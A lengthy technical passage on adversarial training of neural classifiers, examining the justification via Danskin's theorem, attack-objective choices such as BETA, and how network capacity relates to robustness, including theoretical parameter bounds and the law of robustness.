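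On one text task, DDi's gain in accuracy under attack came almost entirely from how it scales updates, not from its choice of direction. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Under an attack that replaces words, accuracy was 17.8% with ordinary training, 19.9% with PGD training and 56.5% with DDi. DDi scales every update to the same length, which made the classifier almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. The attack searches for words whose replacement changes the predicted probabilities, and at that level of confidence the probabilities hardly changed. When Raina and colleagues divided the logits by a suitable constant before attacking, the DDi classifier's accuracy fell to 18.4%. Scaling the updates in ordinary training, without adversarial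 examples, had a similar effect, with accuracy of 47.2% before the correction and 18.8% after it. Raina and colleagues did not test image networks, so scaled updates may or may not have contributed to the early gain on CIFAR-10.

### Many maxima with almost the same loss

Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but a near tie can cause the same trouble. With a single maximiser, the theorem implies that the negative gradient is a descent direction, but this guarantees a lower φ only if the step is short enough. In the |θ| example at θ = 0.01, the only maximiser is δ = 1, and φ falls as θ moves towards zero. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 overshoots to θ = −0.09, where φ is nine times as high.

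Madry and colleagues found such near ties when they restarted PGD many times on the same image. The maxima were far apart but had very similar losses. Cevher shows the same pattern in slides for a later seminar and notes that the perturbations an attack finds are "typically not unique". Because the restarts kept reaching about the same loss, PGD looked like a reliable attack, but the near ties are also a reason to doubt the argument for training on a single PGD example.

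Having several maxima is a problem for training only if their gradients with respect to the weights conflict, and the distance between the maxima in pixel space doesn't determine whether they do. For example, two very different perturbations of a pig photograph might both become less harmful when the network learns to give pigs a higher logit. If the gradients mostly agree, training on one maximum can substitute for training on all of them. This would be consistent with the good results of PGD training, but it is a conjecture and doesn't follow from the theorem.

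Madry and colleagues reported that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply whenever they reduced the learning rate. Overshooting between near ties would cause such drops, but they are also common in ordinary training. The falling loss doesn't prove that φ fell, because the loss PGD finds may be well below φ, as the loss under FGSM was for the FGSM-trained networks. Tests of PGD-trained networks after training give stronger evidence. Better first-order attacks lower their accuracy by only a few percentage points. For one small MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues proved a robust accuracy of 90.26% at ε = 0.1, so training protected most images against every allowed change in at least that case.

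### When the attack finds only a local maximum

Danskin's theorem needs a true maximiser of the loss, but PGD may stop at a lower local maximum. Madry and colleagues answered that the theorem still applies within a smaller region of the allowed set where that local maximum is the highest point. The update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that region, which is a much weaker conclusion because the real attacker can choose perturbations outside it.

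They also ignore the kinks that ReLU units create, arguing that training will almost never land exactly on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that allows for kinks, but it still requires at least one optimal solution. If the point used is not optimal, the computed direction may be zero, and training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD and justifies adversarial training by its results.

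Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proved that an approximate attack can be good enough under certain assumptions. They first needed a measure of how close an attack has come to a maximum. If x′ is the attacked image and q is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x′, their measure under an ℓ∞ limit is

s = ε‖q‖₁ − (x′ − x) · q

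The quantity s is how much more the attacker could raise the loss if the loss were linear around x′. Suppose ε = 0.1, q = (2, −1) and the attack has so far changed two pixels by (0.1, 0). Then s = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, because darkening the second pixel by 0.1 would add another 0.1 to the loss. s is zero when the gradient vanishes or when every pixel with a nonzero slope has moved as far as ε allows in the direction that raises the loss.

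Wang and colleagues make three assumptions. The gradients must change smoothly with the weights and the input, the gradient estimated from a batch must have a variance of at most σ², and the loss must be strongly concave in the input, which means that it curves downwards everywhere in the allowed set by at least some amount μ. If every attack reaches a value of s or less, then after T updates with a suitable learning rate

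average of E‖∇φ‖₂² ≤ 4σ√(MΔ/T) + 2K²s/μ

Here φ is averaged over the training images, Δ is the gap between its starting value and its minimum, M measures how fast φ's gradient can change, and K measures how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the image changes. The first term shrinks with training and halves when T quadruples. Only a better attack can reduce the second term, however long training lasts.

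The second term has this form because strong concavity keeps an approximate maximiser close to the true one. The squared distance between them is at most s/μ, so the squared error in the gradient is at most K²s/μ. The result guarantees only that the gradient of the worst-case loss becomes small on average, which can happen even where that loss is still high.

The third assumption matters most. A strongly concave function has exactly one maximiser on the allowed set, so the assumption rules out the ties that break the corollary. It also conflicts with the many separate maxima that Madry and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues remark that the inner problem becomes more concave as ε shrinks, so their theorem probably describes training at small ε better than at ε = 8/255.

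Wang and colleagues' experiments give another reason not to assume that the best attack is the best training method. When they used the much weaker FGSM instead of PGD for the first 20 of 120 passes through the training data, the final CIFAR-10 network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They then designed a schedule that stops each attack once s reaches a threshold, which falls to zero during training. Under 20-step PGD, the schedule raised the accuracy of a small network from 40.02% to 42.40%, and that of Madry and colleagues' wide design from 45.8% to 48.70%. The gains were smaller, at 0.9 and 1.5 points, when measured by the lower of each network's accuracies under PGD and under an attack on the margin. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples early in training may interfere with learning useful features.

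Even with perfect attacks, training can cycle without converging if the trainer reacts too strongly to each one. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which the attacker and trainer alternate, each making the best response to the other's last move. They proved that play may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium that is robust. The |θ| example behaves the same way if θ must stay between −1 and 1. The trainer answers δ = 1 with θ = −1, the attacker switches to δ = −1, the trainer answers with θ = 1, and the cycle repeats without reaching θ = 0. In practice, adversarial training takes small gradient steps instead of full best responses, which makes these swings less extreme.

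### Separate objectives for attacker and trainer

So far, the attacker and the trainer have used the same loss, which the attacker tries to raise and the trainer tries to lower. Both care about whether the network makes an error, but the error count is flat almost everywhere and gives no useful gradient, so they use cross-entropy instead. Robey and colleagues argue that this substitution is sound for the trainer but not for the attacker. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so making it small also makes the error small. But raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error rises, as the earlier ten-class example showed.

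Their bilevel training method therefore uses BETA as the attack and keeps cross-entropy for the weight update:

minimise over θ: average of CE(θ, x + δ*, y), where δ* maximises the largest wrong logit minus the correct one

Cevher gives results for CIFAR-10 networks, both at the point in training where each was most robust and at the end. The table shows the lowest accuracy that any of five attacks left, among them 40-step PGD, BETA and Auto-PGD:

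| Training method | No attack, best point | Lowest under attack, best point | Lowest under attack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The main benefit of BETA training is that it loses almost no robustness late in training, while PGD training loses about four points. Saving the network at its best point can avoid most of PGD's drop, and BETA's advantage is then 0.7 points with ten steps and 1.6 with twenty. BETA also takes more computation because it attacks each wrong class separately.

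The bilevel method, BETA, does not repair the argument from Danskin's theorem. It still updates the weights on one altered image at a time, so lowering the loss there may raise it elsewhere. The theorem also requires the attacked image to maximise the same loss that training lowers. BETA attacks using a margin but updates the weights using cross-entropy, so the attacked image may not maximise the cross-entropy, even if the attack is exact and its maximiser unique. BETA training therefore lacks the mathematical justification that PGD training has when there is a single maximiser, though it produced slightly more robust networks in these tests.

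## The argument that robust classification needs a larger network

Even with a perfect attack and a reliable way to lower the worst-case loss, training can produce a robust network only if some setting of the weights makes that loss small. Madry and colleagues treat this as a separate condition for robustness. They argue that robust classification takes more capacity than ordinary classification, and they support this with a drawing of points and squares in a plane and with experiments on networks of different widths.

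### From points to boxes

Suppose class A consists of the points (0, 0) and (2, 2), and class B of the point (1.2, 0.8). The line x − y = 0.2 separates them, because x − y is 0 at both A points and 0.4 at the B point.

If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.15, each point becomes the centre of a square box of half-width 0.15, and a robust classifier has to give the whole box the same label. No line can do this. The points (0.05, −0.05) and (2.05, 1.95) lie in the two A boxes, and the point halfway between them, (1.05, 0.95), is a corner of the B box. Any line with both of these A points on one side has their midpoint on that side too.

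The boxes themselves are far apart, so a bent boundary can separate them. It could run up the line x = 0.6 as far as (0.6, 1.4) and then turn right along y = 1.4, with class B below and to the right. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

ReLU(0.6 − x) + ReLU(y − 1.4)

This sum is zero everywhere in the B box and at least 0.45 in the A boxes. A linear classifier cannot represent such a function, but a network with one small hidden layer can.

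The extra capacity, which allows a bent boundary, is necessary only when ε is between 0.1 and 0.6. Below 0.1, the original line remains robust because changing both coordinates by up to ε changes x − y by at most 2ε. The boxes touch when ε reaches 0.6, and beyond that no classifier could be robust on all three points.

The example therefore proves that robust fitting can require more capacity than ordinary fitting, but not that it does for a given network and dataset. A network whose boundary already curves to fit unaltered images may have enough capacity to move that boundary further from them. The number of parameters needed in general is a question for theory. Because the example concerns three known points, it doesn't show whether a larger network would be more robust at new ones.

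### Why a small network may give every image the same label

The line x − y = 0.2 classifies all three points correctly, but the attacker can fool it on each, because a change of 0.15 per coordinate moves x − y by up to 0.3. A classifier that labels every input A is right on two of the three points, and no attack can change its output. No line can do better under attack, because none is robust on all three.

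Adversarial training would lead a linear classifier to this constant answer. Suppose logistic regression scores an input by w₁x + w₂y + b, with higher scores favouring A. With both weights at zero, the best b gives A a probability of 2/3 everywhere. Setting the weights to (−t, t), for a small positive t, lowers the score at the B point by 0.4t, but it also lets the attacker move any score by 0.3t. In the worst case, the score at the B point improves by only 0.1t, while the score at each A point worsens by 0.3t. The loss is twice as sensitive to the score at B as at either A point, but this doesn't make up the difference, so the worst-case loss rises. The worst-case loss is lowest at zero weights, although the same model can fit the unaltered points perfectly.

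Madry and colleagues found that when they trained small networks against PGD on MNIST, at ε = 0.3, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, though the same networks could learn an accurate classifier from unaltered digits. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They doubled all three numbers up to four times, ending with 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units, which multiplied the number of weights between adjacent pairs of these layers by 256. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes from these results that PGD training is useless for low-capacity models.

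The experiment does not distinguish between two possible causes of the collapse. The small networks may be unable to represent any robust classifier that does better than a constant one, as in the linear example. Or better weights may exist, and training may fail to find them because a constant answer is easy to reach early on and hard to leave. Madry and colleagues favour the first explanation, writing that small capacity forces training to sacrifice performance on unaltered images. They also write that, for a fixed set of allowed changes, the value of the min-max problem depends entirely on the architecture. That is true of the lowest loss any weights could achieve, but the final loss also depends on how well the training worked.

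### A fiftyfold fall in loss and two points of accuracy

For CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues compared a ResNet, a common design for image networks, with a version that had ten times as many filters in most layers. Most layers of the wide network therefore had about a hundred times as many weights. The table shows the change from the simple to the wide network for each kind of training, at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale:

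| Trained on | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 20-step PGD | Loss on the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92.7% → 95.2% | 0.8% → 3.5% | 0.00357 → 0.00371 |
| FGSM examples | 87.4% → 90.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0115 → 0.00557 |
| PGD examples | 79.4% → 87.3% | 43.7% → 45.8% | 1.11 → 0.0218 |

The last column is good evidence for the claim about fitting. The simple network fitted unaltered images as closely as the wide one did, so it had enough capacity for ordinary training. On PGD examples, its cross-entropy loss was 1.11, about 50 times the wide network's 0.0218. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 33% and 98% for the correct label, so the wide network had almost completely fitted the adversarial examples that PGD found in its training data.

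With the wide network, accuracy on attacked test images rose by only 2.1 points, compared with 7.9 points on unaltered ones. PGD also reduced the wide network's accuracy by a larger proportion, to 52% of its accuracy without an attack, compared with 55% for the simple network.

Madry and colleagues say that the training loss "corresponds to the value" of their min-max problem, and that this value drops as capacity grows. But they define the problem as an average over the whole data distribution, including images the network has never seen, while the training loss is an average over only the training set. The two averages were far apart for the wide network, which misclassified half of the test images under the 7-step PGD used in training. A network misclassifies an image only if it gives the correct label a probability of at most 0.5, which means a loss of at least 0.69. The average loss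 on attacked test images was therefore at least 0.35, about 16 times the training loss.

The experiment shows that the larger network fits adversarial examples far better, but it gives much weaker evidence that size makes a network robust on new data. Loss on attacked training images can fall while loss on attacked test images rises, as *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* found with longer training. The experiment also compares only two widths, so it cannot show how large a network has to be.

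Extra capacity did not make the FGSM-trained networks robust either. The wider network's training loss was half the narrower one's, but both still misclassified every test image under PGD attack.

### An earlier experiment on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues had already linked size to robustness in 2016. They varied the size of Inception v3, an image network, by multiplying the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. At each size, they trained one network on unaltered ImageNet photographs and another on a mixture of unaltered photographs and one-step adversarial examples.

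Larger networks were more accurate on unaltered images, so Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness by the ratio of accuracy under attack to accuracy without one. For clean-trained networks, the ratio was highest at an intermediate size and fell for networks that were larger or smaller. For adversarially trained networks it kept rising with size, and at twice the normal width it came close to 1 under one-step attacks. (By the same measure, Madry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network was slightly less robust than their simple one.)

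Adding depth also helped. With two extra blocks of layers, accuracy under a one-step attack at ε = 2 rose from 73.5% to 75.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77.6% to 78.1%. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 points in the deeper network, compared with 0.8 points in the shallower one.

A ratio close to 1 means little here, because repeated small steps still fooled these one-step-trained networks on nearly every image. The ratio against repeated attacks mostly rose with network size but never came close to 1. Kurakin and colleagues also trained networks on examples made with repeated steps, but this did not make them more robust, and they suggested that "much larger models" might be necessary. A year later, Madry and colleagues' simple ResNet kept 43.7% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, so some robustness to repeated attacks does not require a very large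 network, at least on small images.

### Transferred attacks on wider networks

Madry and colleagues also reported that adversarial examples transfer less well between larger networks. To explain this, they trained pairs of MNIST networks from different random weights and compared each pair's gradients on the same images. The gradients were less alike in larger networks, so a step that raised one network's loss was less likely to raise the other's.

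Their CIFAR-10 results give a more mixed picture. In this table, the transferred attacks come from a copy with the same design and training but different starting weights, and PGD takes seven steps:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Simple network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, direct PGD | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| PGD-trained, transferred PGD | 57.7% | 64.2% |
| Clean-trained, direct PGD | 1.2% | 4.1% |
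| Clean-trained, transferred PGD | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Clean-trained, direct FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Clean-trained, transferred FGSM | 32.9% | 21.3% |

Of the two PGD-trained networks, the wide one is 6.5 points more accurate than the simple one under transferred PGD, but it is also 7.9 points more accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy under transferred PGD is 74% of its accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 73% for the simple network. Most of its apparent gain in resistance to transferred attacks therefore comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered images.

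For the clean-trained networks the trend reverses, and attacks transfer better between wide networks than between simple ones. On the wide network, transferred attacks are more effective than direct ones, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of gradient masking.

Madry and colleagues also observed in 2017 that "capacity alone helps", meaning that wider clean-trained networks resist one-step attacks better, especially at small ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, direct FGSM leaves the simple network with 27.5% accuracy and the wide one with 32.7%. But under the more damaging of the two FGSM attacks for each network, the simple network has 27.5% accuracy and the wide one 21.3%. The wide network looks more robust to direct FGSM only because its own gradients are a poor guide to its adversarial examples.

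Capacity alone has little apparent benefit against iterative attacks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that PGD reduced the MNIST networks trained on unaltered images to zero accuracy at every size. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with another ResNet widened tenfold. The network classified 94.16% of unaltered images correctly, but PGD at ε = 8 fooled it on 99.6% of the images attacked.

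### How large logit margins imitate robustness

Lee and Chandrakasan measured how much of the apparent benefit of width comes from faults in the attack. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network at widths from 1 to 16 times the smallest, using only unaltered images. The network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1, the widest network was 10.14 points more accurate than the narrowest. When they corrected two faults in the gradient, the difference shrank to 0.41 points.

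The more important fault comes from the logit margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further just by making its logits larger, and at large margins the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes. In an unregularised network four times the smallest width, Lee and Chandrakasan compared the images on which FGSM succeeded and failed:

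| Average per image | FGSM succeeded | FGSM failed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 7.20 | 18.73 |
| Loss before the attack | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| Length of the gradient | 2.07 | 0.034 |

Scaling up all the logits increases the margin at an image without making the image harder to attack. If the margin is m and changes by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm smaller than m/K can change the label. Scaling the logits multiplies m and K by the same factor, so this ratio stays the same.

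Lee and Chandrakasan corrected this fault by changing the target class, as they did for provably trained networks. Without regularisation, the correction lowered accuracy under ℓ2 PGD by 3.79 points for the network of width 4 and by 19.62 points for the network of width 16. Wider networks therefore depend more on vanishing gradients for their apparent robustness. Lee and Chandrakasan do not explain why. One possibility is that each logit in a wider network sums contributions from more hidden units, so margins grow unless the weights shrink enough to compensate.

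The other fault comes from ReLU units that switch on or off during the attack and from max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window. An FGSM step at ε = 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and changed which value was largest in 20.6% of the windows. Lee and Chandrakasan smoothed both operations when computing the gradient.

The difference of 0.41 points may understate the real benefit of width, however, because an ℓ2 limit of 1 is so large that hardly any clean-trained network stays accurate under it. The corrected attack reduced the unregularised network of width 4 to 0.03% accuracy, and when every network is close to zero, their accuracies can't differ much. Lee and Chandrakasan found smaller corrections with other attacks, though those attacks generally still overestimated the accuracy of wide networks.

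They also reduced capacity by pruning a large 28-layer ResNet, repeatedly removing some of the weights and training the rest a little further. As the network shrank without weight decay, which penalises large weights, accuracy fell by more than 25 points under ordinary PGD but by less than one point under the corrected attack. With weight decay, accuracy rose by 3.5 points under ordinary PGD and by less than 0.4 points under the corrected attack.

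A researcher using the ordinary attack could therefore have concluded that pruning either destroys or improves robustness, depending on the weight decay. The apparent improvement arose because long training with weight decay produces networks on which PGD needs more steps to succeed, not because of vanishing gradients. In a related test with increasingly strong weight decay, accuracy under five steps of PGD was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network without regularisation, but under 100 steps the regularised network's accuracy fell below 0.1%.

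The pattern does not hold for every dataset and network design. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, widening the network changed accuracy under attack by about 6 points, compared with about 25 on CIFAR-10. Some wider SVHN networks looked less robust than narrower ones, and correcting the attack sometimes increased the difference. On a reduced version of ImageNet, VGG networks, an older design, behaved much as on CIFAR-10, while the accuracy of 50-layer ResNets hardly depended on width.

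### Conflicting results for clean-trained networks

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, also found that the benefit of width depends on the attack. They varied the number of filters in networks trained on clean images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. To remove the effect of ordinary accuracy, they attacked only images that each network had classified correctly. Wider networks did better against FGSM and PGD but worse against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The gradients of the loss with respect to the input also shrank as the networks grew. Sun and colleagues concluded that more capacity does not bring real robustness.

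They attribute the difference to a contrast between gradient-based and optimisation-based attacks, but Carlini and Wagner's attack also uses gradients. It follows the gradient of a margin loss instead of cross-entropy, so the result fits Lee and Chandrakasan's explanation well. Sun and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded but not how large a change it needed, so a wide network could be easier for this attack to fool and still require larger changes.

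Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. They review decades of conflicting results. According to a 1993 analysis, networks with fewer units are less sensitive to small input changes, while later work on linear models found that extra parameters can make a model more or less robust. They suspected that failed attacks might explain the contradictions among experiments, so they checked whether their own attacks had failed.

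They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each in ten sizes that differed only in width, using unaltered images. They then attacked 1,000 test images with PGD over a range of perturbation limits. In all three designs, the larger networks made fewer errors under attack. None of six automated indicators of attack failure gave a warning for PGD, and repeating the test with AutoAttack showed the same trend.

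Vanishing cross-entropy gradients probably don't explain this result, because AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss and random search avoid them. Gupta and colleagues also estimated how fast each network's logit differences can change, which is the K in the ratio m/K. For the fully connected network and the ResNet, the estimate fell as robust accuracy rose. But this estimate is only a lower bound from sampled points, and their upper bound showed no useful trend.

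The results may conflict less than they seem. Gupta and colleagues tested many limits, including small ones at which clean-trained networks still classify many images correctly, and a real advantage can show up there. Lee and Chandrakasan's 0.41 points come from a limit at which almost no images are still classified correctly. Gupta and colleagues also included networks too small to fit their training data, and their measure counts the extra errors these networks make even without an attack. However, they report that robustness kept improving at sizes where ordinary accuracy had nearly stopped improving.

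Larger clean-trained networks are thus probably somewhat more robust to small changes, though PGD with cross-entropy can greatly exaggerate the difference. This added robustness does not come close to replacing adversarial training. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked 28-layer ResNets of the same design on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255. Under the corrected attack, the clean-trained network without regularisation had 0% accuracy, and the PGD-trained one had 64.82%.

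### Model size and other kinds of change

A more recent comparison covers much larger models but a different kind of robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after a change, and averaged it over six kinds of change. Across the models, the average followed

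attack success rate (%) ≈ 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(number of parameters)

so that a model with ten times as many parameters had a success rate about 13 points lower. Larger models had usually trained on more images as well. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in parameters still lowered the rate by 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in training images by only 0.5.

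None of the six kinds of change used the gradients of the model under attack. They were:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of geometric patterns laid over the image
- manipulations with objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs
- standard corruptions such as noise and blur
- artistic versions of the same subjects, such as paintings.

Many of these changes are visible, and Zimmerli and colleagues set no limit on their size. Most are not chosen to harm a particular model as much as possible, and neither was Szegedy and colleagues' random noise. We therefore cannot infer from the trend how these models would perform against PGD, and Zimmerli and colleagues call for gradient-based attacks to test whether it holds.

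Even for these changes, size was not the only way to gain robustness. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated, unlabeled images, had a success rate of 10.3%, about half of what the formula predicts for its 1.14 billion parameters. An ordinary ResNet with 26 million parameters came close to human accuracy on images with geometric patterns after it was trained on such images.

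## How many parameters robust fitting requires in theory

In the three-point example, a straight boundary fitted the points, but only a bent one fitted the boxes around them. Several theorems extend this example to n training points in d dimensions and address how many parameters a network needs. For a dataset the size of MNIST, the number ranges from a few hundred to tens of billions, depending on how large the allowed changes are compared with the distance between classes, how precise the weights can be, and whether the training labels contain noise. Most of these theorems concern fitting the training data, and they usually measure changes in ℓ2.

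### Two balls that almost touch

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a common measure of capacity in learning theory. For a family of classifiers, it is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any four points have some labelling that no line can produce. For a neural network, the family is every classifier that the architecture can produce with different weights.

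Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, used VC dimension to compare plain and robust fitting. They considered any n points that lie more than 2ε apart, with any assignment of two labels. A family that can always fit the points alone has a VC dimension of at least n, and one four-layer design can do this with a VC dimension of order n log n. A family that can always fit the whole ball of radius ε around each point has a VC dimension of at least order nd.

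The proof is easiest to see with two balls and d points in a tiny cluster, each point a small step from the centre along its own axis. However the points are labelled, a flat boundary separates the two labels. Two balls of radius ε, one on each side of this boundary, can cover the two groups because the balls are so much larger than the cluster that their surfaces are nearly flat there. A classifier that is correct on both balls is also correct on all d points, so a family that can robustly fit any two such balls can label the d points in every way. Its VC dimension is therefore at least d, which is 784 for MNIST images. For n balls, Gao and colleagues repeat the construction in n/2 places far apart and get nd/2 points.

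This is a worst case because the balls almost touch and a single network design must fit every arrangement of points and labels, whereas real digits have one labelling that follows a pattern. The theorem also doesn't cover new data.

The number of parameters needed for a given VC dimension depends on the network's depth. With a fixed number of layers, a network with p parameters has a VC dimension of at most order p log p, so robustly fitting every such dataset takes about d times as many parameters as plain fitting, ignoring logarithms. In deeper networks, the VC dimension can grow roughly as p², so a VC dimension of nd requires only about √(nd) parameters, or 6,900 for data of MNIST's size.

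### How the cost grows with the size of the change

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measured the radius ε against the separation between classes. If s is half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels, their robustness ratio is

ρ = ε / s

At ρ = 0 the network only has to fit the points, and at ρ = 1 balls from different classes touch. (The three-point example with ε = 0.15 had a ratio of 0.25 by the same formula in ℓ∞.) The two-ball argument uses ratios just below 1.

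To fit n training examples without robustness, a ReLU network needs only about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and that many are sufficient. For MNIST's 60,000 images, that would be about 245 parameters. Each weight would have to be extremely precise. With two classes, n arbitrary labels contain n bits, so √n weights have to hold about √n bits each. For MNIST, that means about 245 bits per weight, compared with the 32 that single precision provides.

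Kim and colleagues prove that the following numbers of parameters are enough to fit any n points robustly, leaving out constants, logarithms and a small term for the input layer:

| Ratio ρ | Sufficient parameters | Upper end of the range for n = 60,000, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | 0.00000012 |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | n · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) | 0.007 |
| From there to 1 | n · d² · ρ⁴ | 1 |

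In the first range, robust fitting needs no more parameters than plain fitting, so extra capacity is not always necessary. But for data of MNIST's size, this range covers only changes up to about a ten-millionth of s. Doubling ρ multiplies the number of parameters that suffices by 1.4 in the middle range and by 16 in the last.

The result for the middle range is weaker than full robustness because it allows the network to misclassify a small part of each ball, as long as a random point in the ball rarely falls there. That part can be made arbitrarily small, but an attacker doesn't choose points at random, so adversarial examples may remain. Kim and colleagues can remove these errors by adding units whose output, unlike that of ReLU units, can jump from one value to another.

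The fourth power comes from how the construction compresses the input. It projects the points from d dimensions to m, which multiplies the distances between them by about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of each ball unchanged. The projected balls are guaranteed to stay apart if ρ is at most 0.4√(m/d), so m has to grow in proportion to ρ²d. Layers of width m have about m² weights, which gives the factor ρ⁴d².

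Kim and colleagues also prove that some datasets require a wide first layer. In their example, one class has a single point at the origin and the other has d points, each one unit along a different axis. A first layer with m units computes m weighted sums of the inputs, so the rest of the network cannot respond to a change that leaves all m sums the same. Such changes form a subspace of at least d − m dimensions, and at least one axis point lies within √(m/d) of it. If ρ exceeds √(m/d), an attacker can shift that point and the origin so that the network must give both the same output. The first layer therefore needs at least ρ²d units. For d = 784 and ρ = 0.5, this is 196 units, with about 154,000 weights if each unit connects to every pixel. Under an ℓ∞ limit, any ρ above 0.5 requires about as many units as pixels, provided there are more images than pixels.

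At ρ = 0.5, about 2.3 billion parameters are sufficient for data of MNIST's size. This is about 15,000 times the necessary number, so the true requirement could lie almost anywhere between the two. The necessary number also depends on the layers being fully connected. Convolutional networks, such as the MNIST networks of 2017, reuse a few weights across the whole image, so they can have many first-layer units with few parameters.

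### The law of robustness

These bounds apply to the hardest possible dataset. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved one that holds for almost every random sample from a suitable distribution. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function f, which is the smallest L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′

L is the steepest slope of f anywhere. As with logit margins, limiting the slope protects the label. If the sign of f gives the label and f equals +1 at an image, changing the image by less than 1/L cannot alter its label.

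The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The labels are noisy, meaning that the input does not fully determine the label. The average variance of the label for a given input is σ².
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small L is nearly constant over most of them. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
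- The function has p parameters, none of them enormous, and depends smoothly on them.

With high probability, every such function whose mean squared error on the n training points is at most σ² − τ then has

L ≥ (τ/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithms. An error below σ² means that the function has fitted some of the noise, so this is a theorem about fitting.

The main idea of the proof takes only a few steps. Suppose that the labels are random, +1 or −1, and fix one function before drawing the data. Since the function is nearly constant over most inputs, it can be close to +1 on many of them or close to −1 on many of them, but not both. For one of the two labels, the chance of a match is at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance of fitting all n labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like a collection of roughly e^p different functions. The chance that any of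 them fits is therefore at most about

e^p · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(p − nd/L²)

which is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L².

A function therefore needs about nd parameters for L to stay constant as the data grow. This is the number of brightness values in the training set, which is about 47 million (60,000 × 784) for MNIST and about 154 million (50,000 × 3,072) for CIFAR-10. With only n parameters, L must be of order √d, which is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10. Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough when the points lie far enough apart. Their function stores every training image and has a smooth bump of the right sign around each one.

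### Comparing the law with the MNIST networks of 2017

Bubeck and Sellke tried to connect the law to the MNIST networks that Madry and colleagues trained at different sizes. By their reading, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then rose more slowly to about 95% at 3 million. Both network sizes are far below 47 million parameters. Images of digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels would allow, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150. The law then predicts between one and ten million parameters, while the classical rule of one parameter per training point predicts tens of thousands.

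They call this comparison "highly speculative", and it is only weak support for the law. The assumed dimensions span a factor of ten, yet the jump at 200,000 parameters still falls below the predicted range. The law concerns training error and slopes in ℓ2, whereas the experiment measured accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks. The jump could also come from small networks getting stuck on a constant answer during training, even if better weights exist. The full 47 million would also be consistent with the experiment, because with 3 million parameters the law only requires L to be at least of order √(47/3), or about 4.

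Bubeck and Sellke used the same reasoning to estimate that robust ImageNet networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as robustly trained networks had at the time.

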